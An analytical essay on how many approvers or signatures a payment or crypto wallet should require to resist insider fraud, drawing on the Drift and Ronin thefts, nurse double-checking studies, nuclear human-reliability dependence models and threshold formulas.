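Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. A five-member "Security Council" controlled the platform, and any two members could authorise an action. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the attackers tricked two members into signing transactions in advance that handed over administrative control. Transactions on Drift's network normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these remained valid indefinitely. The security firm BlockSec,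 whose reconstruction used Drift's own timeline, found that the attackers held the signed transactions until they chose to use them, then completed the takeover in two quick steps.

Investigators at TRM Labs blamed both the deception of the signers and a change to the council that left no delay between approval and execution (The Hacker News, 2026). A delay might have given somebody time to notice and object. According to CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update*, Drift later said that contributors' devices may also have been compromised, and it brought in the security firm Mandiant to investigate. So some of what looks like deception may have been attackers bypassing the signers.

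Approvals that never expire help an attacker even when each signer is careful. Suppose two of five signers must approve an action, and an attacker has a 2% chance each week of misleading any given signer. If approvals last a week, the attacker must mislead two signers in the same week, and has a 3.8% chance of doing so within ten weeks. If approvals never expire, the attacker can mislead one signer in the first week and another in the ninth, and the chance rises to 23%.

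In March 2022, thieves stole about $620 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine keys, and the game's developer, Sky Mavis, controlled four. A fifth belonged to an organisation of players, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended after a few weeks, but nobody revoked the permission. Thieves could therefore obtain all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis alone. The company took six days to notice the loss.

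In all three cases the rule worked as written, but far fewer separate judgements were made than signatures given. The cases are much weaker evidence about insiders, because the attackers came from outside. The NUS FinTech Lab notes that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the Bybit theft to North Korea. Hackers beyond the reach of the police can keep trying at little risk, while an employee whose fraud fails may lose a career, so the attempt rate λ could be very different for insiders. But an employee has an ordinary reason to ask for a signature and may know which colleague signs without reading, which raises p. We also can't estimate p from these thefts, because nobody has counted the false transactions that signers refused.

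### Two signatures on a medicine

Hospitals provide better evidence on how often people really check. Many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them, and researchers can observe these checks directly. The mistakes are honest, but the second nurse is in a similar position to an approver asked to confirm a colleague's payment.

The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out the required double check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse "primed" the second, for example by reading out the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. A hospital that audited the signatures would have found nearly full compliance, even though nurses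 rarely did the check as intended.

Staff shortages are one reason people approve things without really checking them. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and some considered them pointless for familiar drugs. One asked why she should go through the whole process when the dose hadn't changed in three shifts. The same reasoning would help a finance officer who submits a false invoice after years of honest ones from the same supplier.

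People may also skip the second check even when they are otherwise alert. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports on a simulation in which hospital staff looked for planted errors and hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six of the eight, but completed a median of only one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dosage, and fewer than 30% completed any other single item.

Whether double-checking reduces errors at all is harder to say:

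- *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions, and estimates that checking cut the risk by 30%. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers do better than one, partly because most studies never established whether the checks were independent.
- *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* cites a randomised trial in the United States that linked double-checking to fewer errors of any type.
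- *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with those that double-checked everything (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.6).

The 24 units with no double check during preparation weaken the Italian result. If double-checking explained the pattern, these units should have done worst, but their odds were 1.65 times those of the units that checked everything, a difference well within chance (0.5 to 5.4). The units also reported their own errors, and those that look hardest may find the most errors.

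The studies do not rule out that a truly independent second check works well, but this is hard to test because so few people carry one out.

### How one signature affects the next

Nuclear engineers needed a way to put numbers on this problem. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, provide five levels of "dependence" between one person's error and the next. Let N be the chance that the second person fails when nothing about the first affects him. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five levels follow from one formula. Once the first person has failed, the second fails with chance

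w + (1 − w) · N,

where the weight w is the degree of dependence. It is 0 for independent people and 1 for a second person who always repeats the first one's mistake. The handbook sets it at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. With w = 1/20, for example, the formula becomes 1/20 + 19N/20, or (1 + 19N)/20.

The table uses N = 0.01 for both approvers and applies the results to the payment example, where a single approver with that N leaves an expected loss of $10,000 a year.

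| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first has failed | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | $100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 | $595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 | $1,514 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 | $5,050 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | $10,000 |

Dependence between approvers increases the expected loss by a larger proportion when the approvers are careful than when the insider is good at fooling them. At N = 0.01, an independent second approver removes 99% of the remaining loss, while a highly dependent one removes about half, so high dependence multiplies the expected loss by 50. At N = 0.5, high dependence raises the expected loss by half, from $250,000 to $375,000.

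Swain and Guttmann consider complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They expect dependence to grow when people work close together in time and space, and when they have similar status and training. For a routine task, they assume high dependence between successive checkers and advise giving no credit for more than two.

They also describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, then watch the assembler apply it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter, and stopped when the inspector told him to. An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

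An insider with a vote can exploit the same habit, because her signature may be the first one her colleague sees. Suppose he would approve a fraudulent payment 1% of the time if he judged it independently. If he relies heavily on her signature, the formula for high dependence gives 50.5%, and with one outside approval the expected loss rises from $10,000 a year to $505,000. The handbook's method was not designed for this use. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, exclude deliberate sabotage and assume that everyone means well. The colleague here does mean well, but the method makes no allowance for an insider who chooses when to seek approval or whom to ask.

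Little evidence supports the weights, which Swain and Guttmann chose because they gave believable answers. They rejected a simpler scale of roughly 25%, 50% and 75% because even its lowest step was too far from independence. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used the resulting equations unchanged for over four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data became available.

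Yang and Park's own estimates come from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. For eight pairs of actions, w ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each estimate is based on one or two joint failures in at most 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about one person checking another.

Swain and Guttmann describe an older experiment by Harris and Chaney in which electronics inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about another 15% on each of the next two, or roughly 75% in total. If every inspection had found 45% of the remaining defects, the total would have been 83%. In the formula, w is about 0.4 for the second inspection and 0.17 for the third. These values may partly reflect defects that were hard for anyone to see. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. The inspectors knew it was an experiment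 and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expect later checkers in ordinary work to be less motivated.

A company could estimate w for its own approvers with test payments. Suppose 40 forged invoices get past the first approver, and the second then misses ten of them. If the second misses 5% of forgeries when working alone, independence would predict two misses out of 40. Yang and Park's method gives

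w = (10 − 2) / (40 × 0.95) = 0.21,

which lies between moderate and high. The excess has two possible causes. The second approver may be trusting the first one's signature, or the 40 forgeries may simply be the best ones. To tell these apart, the company could give similar forgeries that had fooled the first approver to the second without showing the signature. If the second then caught more of them, the signature was to blame, and hiding it would help.

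Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one action to the next. They argue that neither a different team nor a long interval guarantees independence, but that new information can break the dependence if it is strong enough to change somebody's mind. An approver checking a payment might get such information by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, instead of rereading the invoice.

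The method Whaley and Kelly discuss, a simplified successor to the handbook's, assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless the analyst can justify a lower level. They limit this rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder. If approvers worked that way, with N = 0.01 and the first judging the payment afresh, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year with one approver, $1,514 with two and $765 with three. With three independent approvers, it would be $1 a year.

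### When sharing a task makes people careless

In the handbook's model, the second checker does worse because of what the first has done. Both may also do worse because they share the job, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey looked for this effect among 36 people doing three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. One task was to cross-check a highly reliable automated process, and participants either had sole responsibility for this task or shared it.

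Cymek ran two more experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which also tested whether telling people how well they had performed individually would reduce loafing. The subtitle, "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", gives the main conclusion.

Suppose an approver working alone fails with probability p, and sharing the job raises this to q for each of two approvers. If they fail independently, both fail with probability q², so the pair is no better than one approver working alone when q = √p. For p = 0.01, q would have to reach 0.1, making each approver ten times as likely to fail. For p = 0.05 it would have to reach 0.22, and for p = 0.5 it would have to reach 0.71. A modest amount of loafing can therefore cancel the benefit of a second approver against a very persuasive insider, for whom p is high, but not against a clumsy one.

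Swain and Guttmann call it a misconception that workers who expect a check make so many more errors that the plant would do better without one, and they know of no such case in the work they cover. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many to cancel the benefit. But here they assume that the checker stays alert, and they admit that later checkers may regard the task as "make-work".

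### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. More guards can bring shared failures, since any one of them may be an insider who helps defeat the rest. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work. Finally, managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation.

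The last danger applies readily to payments. Suppose a company has one approver, who fails 5% of the time, and its expected loss is $50,000 a year. It adds a second approver, assumes the two fail independently, and therefore triples the amount in the account to $30 million. It now expects to lose $7,500 a year. If the approvers are highly dependent, both fail 2.6% of the time and the expected loss is about $79,000, more than before the company added the second approver.

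As an invented example of the insider problem, suppose a site with no guards expects to lose $1 million a year to outsiders. Each guard halves the remaining loss but adds $50,000 a year in expected theft by guards. The total expected loss is $550,000 a year with one guard and $262,500 with four, but a fifth guard raises it to $281,250.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three hypotheses by simulating the addition of guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of them, including the one about shared failures. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how often real sites have so many guards that adding another does harm.

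Sagan's argument about insiders is also weaker for approvers than for guards. A guard usually has some access to what he protects, so each new guard is another person who could steal it or let a thief in. An approver who can only agree to or refuse a payment cannot take the money alone, and if every approver must consent, adding one creates no new way to steal it. A new approver does add risk if he also receives a password to the payment system, or if the company adds approvers without raising the number of signatures it requires.

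## Choosing the number of approvers

A company should add an approver as long as the loss that the approver prevents exceeds what the approver costs. The cost includes the time spent on checking, the delay to honest payments, the honest payments that an approver wrongly refuses, and the risk of lockout, in which too few approvers are available for the company to reach its own money. If a payment already needs m outside approvals, one more is worth requiring when

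λ · E[ G(S) · p(S)ᵐ · (1 − p(S)) ] > C,

where C is the annual cost of the extra approver and E again stands for the average over attempts. The left side is the expected loss with m approvals minus the expected loss with m + 1. It counts only the thefts that would get past the first m approvers and that the next one would stop.

### What each approver saves

The table applies the rule to the payment example, with the earlier mix of 90% weak and 10% strong insiders.

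| Outside approver | Annual saving if every insider were average | Actual annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| First | $941,000 | $941,000 |
| Second | $55,519 | $33,910 |
| Third | $3,276 | $12,589 |
| Fourth | $193 | $6,251 |

A company that assumes approvers fail independently, and so multiplies the average failure chance by itself, overvalues the second approver and undervalues the third. It expects the second to stop 94% of the thefts the first missed, when the true figure is 57%, so it expects almost nothing to be left for the third to catch.

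Whether these errors matter depends on how much an approver costs. Suppose the company makes 2,000 honest payments a year. Each check costs $5 in labour and delay. Each approver wrongly refuses 1% of honest payments, and each wrongful refusal costs $50 to sort out. An approver then costs about $11,000 a year. Using the average figures, the company would stop at two approvers, but a third would save it about $1,800 a year after costs. With 8,000 payments a year, the second approver costs $43,560. Using the average figures, the company would still add a second approver, but it would lose $9,650 a year by doing so.

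The attempt rate λ matters more than either mistake. With 2,000 payments a year, the best number of approvers is one if insiders attempt a theft every fifty years (λ = 0.02), three if they try every ten years, and five if they try every two years (λ = 0.5). A company cannot determine from available data which of these rates is closest to its own.

A shared failure reduces what the second and third approvers save, by an amount that depends on who can cause it. If 1% of all attempts defeat every approver at once, each approver saves 1% less. The second then saves $33,571 and the third $12,463, so the company would still want three. If instead only strong insiders know how to falsify the approvers' display, and they succeed half the time, the second approver saves $21,410 and the third only $6,339, which is less than the third costs. With two approvers in place, the expected loss is then $62,590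 a year. A reliable display would save $37,500 of that, about six times what a third approver would save.

### Honest payments

Requiring more approvals also blocks more honest payments. Sah and Stiglitz show that raising the number of approvals a committee requires lowers the chance of accepting any project, good or bad. They also study a "hierarchy", in which each level sees only the projects that the level below has approved. If each level approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂, n levels approve them with probabilities p₁ⁿ and p₂ⁿ. If each approver passes 99% of honest payments, two approvers together pass 98% and five pass 95%.

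The best number of levels, treating n as continuous, is

n = ln( β · ln p₂ / ln p₁ ) / ln( p₁ / p₂ ),

where β compares the total at stake in bad projects with the total at stake in good ones, after allowing for the cost of evaluation. It follows from setting the derivative of p₁ⁿ − β · p₂ⁿ to zero. In the payment example with 2,000 payments, β is about 0.91, p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is the average 0.059, which gives n = 1.97. The formula therefore recommends two approvers, one fewer than the best number for the mixed population, because it gives every bad project the same chance of approval.

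Sah and Stiglitz find that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when evaluation costs more or when bad projects are rarer. They also note that a hierarchy needs fewer evaluations than a committee, since later levels never review what earlier ones rejected. That saving is trivial for payments, because nearly all of them are honest. Three approvers in sequence make 2.97 checks per honest payment instead of a committee's three, but if each takes a day, the payment waits three days instead of one. It is usually better for approvers to work at the same time, which also prevents them from relying on one another's signatures.

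### Lockout

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to cancel the result of its leadership election because a trustee had lost a key. According to Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. The IACR held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

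If each trustee has an independent 1% chance of losing a key, a rule that needs all three keys fails about 3% of the time, and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03%. But a 2-of-3 rule would have let any two trustees read the votes without the third.

A missing approver on a bank account usually causes a delay while the company appoints another, but losing cryptocurrency keys can make the money permanently unreachable. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost in a year and there are no spares, every additional required key adds about $100,000 a year to the expected loss on $10 million. That is far more than a third approver saves in the payment example, so the owner needs spare keys before requiring more signatures.

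Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calculated the risks of approving a wrong decision and of being unable to act for the "security councils" that can overrule the software on some connected networks. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), he assumes that each member independently has a 10% chance of being "broken", which means both signing wrong decisions and failing to sign right ones. A 4-of-7 council has a 0.27% chance that four or more members are broken, which is enough to cause either failure. Moving to 6-of-8 cuts the chance of a wrong decision by a factor of about 117, to 0.0023%, but raises the chance that the council cannot act by a factor of 14, to 3.8%. Buterin still prefers 6-of-8 because the council is only a backup for the software. He adds that real members are not independent, since they could collude or be compromised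 by the same hack.

The effect of an extra key also depends on how keys fail. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, distinguishes keys that are lost (nobody has them), leaked (the owner and the attacker both have them) and stolen (only the attacker has them). If keys can only be stolen, each with a 5% chance, a 2-of-3 rule fails 0.73% of the time. A fourth key doesn't help under any rule. Both 2-of-4 and 3-of-4 fail 1.4% of the time, because each stolen key brings the thief closer to the threshold and takes the owner further from it. The failure rate falls below 0.73% only with a fifth key and a 3-of-5 rule. A corrupt approver who signs frauds and blocks honest payments has the same effect as a stolen key.

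### A formula for the threshold

Ray and Saraswathi combine theft and lockout in one expected loss for a Bitcoin owner. Let τ be the threshold as a fraction, so that a 2-of-3 rule has τ = 2/3. Let U(τ) be the chance that the owner can assemble enough keys and A(τ) the chance that an attacker can. The owner loses the full value V whenever the owner cannot reach the money. If both sides can, each is equally likely to get it. The expected loss is therefore

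V · [ ½ · U(τ) · A(τ) + 1 − U(τ) ].

To get an explicit answer, they assume that

U(τ) = 1 − aτ²/2 and A(τ) = 1 − bτ²/2,

where a and b measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker. Writing x for τ² and multiplying out, the expression in square brackets becomes

½ − (b − a)x/4 + abx²/8.

Its slope is zero when abx = b − a, and since the x² term is positive, this point is a minimum. The best threshold is

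τ* = √( (b − a) / (ab) ).

An optimal threshold τ* exists only if b exceeds a, so that a higher threshold hinders the attacker more than the owner. For a = 1 and b = 2.5, τ* is 0.77, between 3-of-4 and 4-of-5. At that threshold, the owner is locked out 30% of the time and the expected loss is 38.8% of V. The familiar 2-of-3 rule gives an expected loss of 39.5% of V, less than one percentage point higher. These inputs are illustrative, and a real wallet would need much better odds to attract customers.

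The coin-toss assumption has a larger effect. Eyal counts every case in which both sides hold enough keys as a total loss, because a thief can offer almost the whole sum in transaction fees to get his transfer processed first. With the same a and b, Eyal's assumption moves the best threshold to 0.89, where the attacker's chance reaches zero. Above 0.89, the formula for A(τ) gives negative probabilities.

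Ray and Saraswathi also conclude that an owner whose keys become more secure should raise the threshold. The payment model usually implies the opposite. If every approver's failure chance falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the saving from a second approver drops from $47,500 a year to $9,900, since the first already stops nearly everything. The two models disagree because of the shape of A(τ), where each equal increase in τ lowers the attacker's chance by more than the one before. With b = 2.5, raising τ from 0 to 0.2 lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers it by 35. By contrast, when approvers fail independently at low rates, the first few approvals prevent most of the loss. This pattern seems more realistic for a company choosing how many signatures to require.

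### Do equal fractions give equal protection?

The formula gives 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 the same expected loss, but if approvers are independent and p = 0.05, the expected loss from the clerk is $7,250 a year under 2-of-3 and $86 under 4-of-6. Lockout is also less likely with the larger group. If each officer has a 5% chance of being unavailable, too few remain 0.73% of the time under 2-of-3 and 0.22% of the time under 4-of-6.

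The gap between 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 narrows sharply when insiders differ in ability. Against the mix of weak and strong insiders, the expected loss is about $50,300 a year under 2-of-3 and $34,400 under 4-of-6. Strong insiders cause nearly all of the loss, and they beat 2-of-3 half the time and 4-of-6 about a third of the time. A company that knew only the fraction k/n would still misjudge its loss by nearly $16,000 a year, which is more than adding a third approver saves, so it has to choose k and n separately. Sah and Stiglitz reach a compatible result for committees, in which the best k rises as members join, but by less than the number who join.

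### Thresholds that change over time

Bitcoin lets an owner write a rule that changes after a set period. In an example from Ray and Saraswathi, a company's three top executives hold keys under a 2-of-3 rule. After a year, any one of them can release the money, and after five years the chairman can do so alone, in case all three keys are lost.

They find that thresholds should fall in this way if the owner and the attacker both become less able to use the keys. The best threshold for each stage satisfies

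τ² = [ b + a(1 − 2/R) ] / (ab),

where R is the average factor by which the attacker's chance has changed during that stage, giving more weight to times when the owner is more likely to have access. With R = 1 this is the original formula, so the owner's forgetfulness alone is no reason to change the rule. With a = 1 and b = 2.5, an attacker whose chance has fallen by a fifth (R = 0.8) justifies lowering the threshold from 0.77 to 0.63. One whose chance has risen by a fifth justifies raising it to 0.86.

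In Ray and Saraswathi's formula, R is larger in each later stage whenever the attacker's chance is growing, however slowly, and the best threshold rises. This contradicts their statement that thresholds should still fall if the attacker gains access more slowly than the owner loses it.

An insider's chance probably grows, since people who stay learn the controls and their colleagues' habits. A falling threshold is also dangerous when the key holders might steal. Once the example company's rule drops to one signature, each of the three executives has sole control and m is zero. The company would have to move its money to a new 2-of-3 lock before the year ended, and an executive who wanted to steal the money would only have to prevent the move.

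### Can extra rules help the insider?

A model from MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggests that too many rules can give an insider more freedom. *Percolation Model of Insider Threats to Assess the Optimum Number of Rules* (Kepner, Gadepally and Michaleas, 2014) represents a workplace as a line of length 1 and each rule as a boundary at a random point on it. The gaps between boundaries are the room people have to act. Ordinary employees need a gap of at least Lmin to do their jobs. Where two boundaries are closer than that, employees routinely cross one of them, and an insider can cross it too without standing out.

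With N rules, the average gap for an ordinary employee is 1/(N + 1). For the insider it is approximately

1 / ( N · exp(−(N + 1) · Lmin) + 1 ),

which is smallest when N = 1/Lmin. If Lmin is 0.01, the insider's average gap is 0.032 with 50 rules, 0.027 with 100 and 0.23 with 500.

The evidence for this is thin. The result follows from assuming that people ignore rules that are too close together, and the only other support is computer simulation and an analogy with percolation, a physical theory of how connected clusters form. Kepner and colleagues tested none of this on insiders, but they cite a survey of more than 2,000 executive assistants in which 10% had destroyed or removed damaging information and 5.1% had falsified vouchers or expense accounts. The survey shows that employees break rules for their bosses, but not that an excess of rules causes it.

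An approval is also harder to ignore than most rules, because the payment system will not release money without the signature. The more likely danger is social loafing, in which approvers take less care because others are also checking, so p rises with m. Adding a third approver does not reduce risk if each approver's chance of failure rises from 0.05 to 0.136, or from 0.5 to 0.63 against a strong insider. A company that adds approvers should therefore use test payments to check whether the existing ones become less careful.

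### Alternatives to another approver

A company with one approver and an expected loss of $59,000 a year could spend its money on something other than a second approver. The table compares four measures, using the same mix of insiders for each. Its inputs are invented, but it shows which part of the model each measure changes.

| Measure | Term it changes | Expected loss a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
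| A second approver like the first | m rises from 1 to 2 | $25,090 | $33,910 |
| A limit of $2 million per payment | G, the size of the loss | $21,193 | $37,807 |
| A delay that gives an even chance of cancelling a theft | The chance of success, which halves | $29,500 | $29,500 |
| A different kind of check that misses 10% of thefts by any insider | p for the second approval, now 0.1 regardless of s | $5,900 | $53,100 |

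The figure for the limit is based on the assumptions that the insider needs five payments to empty the account, that the approver judges each payment independently, and that a refusal ends the attempt. If one forged contract justifies all five payments, the limit saves nothing unless somebody notices the theft before the last one.

Brazil's central bank limited the size of some transfers in September 2025, after criminals had targeted at least $315 million in a series of hacks, according to Central Banking's *Brazil steps up financial system security after hacks*. It set a cap of 15,000 reais (about $2,770) for payment firms that it had not authorised and that connected to the financial network through outside technology providers. The bank's governor said 99% of corporate transfers were already below that amount, according to Ayres's *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial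 system*. Under such a cap, a thief needs more than 3,600 transfers to take $10 million, and each transfer gives somebody another chance to notice the theft.

If a company requires a third signature only on the largest 1% of payments, the cost of the third approver falls from nearly $11,000 a year to about $110. An insider can then avoid the third approver by splitting the theft into smaller payments, so the company also needs a limit on the total anyone can send in a week or a month.

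A delay multiplies a theft's chance of success by 1 − d, where d is the chance that somebody notices the theft and cancels it in time. If d is one half, adding a delay to two approvals saves $12,545 a year, almost exactly what a third approver saves. But a delay can also stop thefts that deceive every approver at once. If strong insiders can falsify the display, a delay saves $31,295 a year, while a third approver saves only $6,339. This assumes that whoever watches during the delay has a separate source of information. Drift had removed its delay shortly before it was robbed.

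Buterin proposes letting any one council member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which would give the others time to respond to a serious software fault. A company could use a similar rule for large payments, requiring several people to release the money but only one to delay it. An obstructive employee could then delay a legitimate payment but not take the money.

The last measure in the table could be a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file. It saves over $19,000 a year more than a second ordinary approver, even though it misses 10% of thefts and an ordinary approver misses only 5.9% on average. A second ordinary approver would miss 42.5% of the thefts that got past the first, whereas the call would still miss only 10% of them, because it is equally hard for weak and strong insiders to defeat. Any check unaffected by the insider's skill would therefore be a better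 choice than a second ordinary approver if it missed fewer than 42.5% of thefts.

The benefit of adding a different kind of approver also depends on how the rule uses it. In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) prove that no single rule for combining passwords, keys and other credentials is best for every set of failure probabilities. If one credential has a 10% chance of being lost and another has a 10% chance of leaking, using both is no better than using one, whether the rule accepts either or requires both. But with more credentials, they find that adding a few easily lost ones, such as passwords without a backup, to a set of well-kept keys can make a wallet orders of magnitude less likely to fail.

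Eyal's calculations suggest that every payment should require any key that is rarely lost but often leaks, and that a key that almost never leaks should be sufficient alone. Only the first rule applies to approvers. Adding a required approver who is always available but easily fooled does little harm, but letting a company's most careful officer release payments alone would give that officer sole control.
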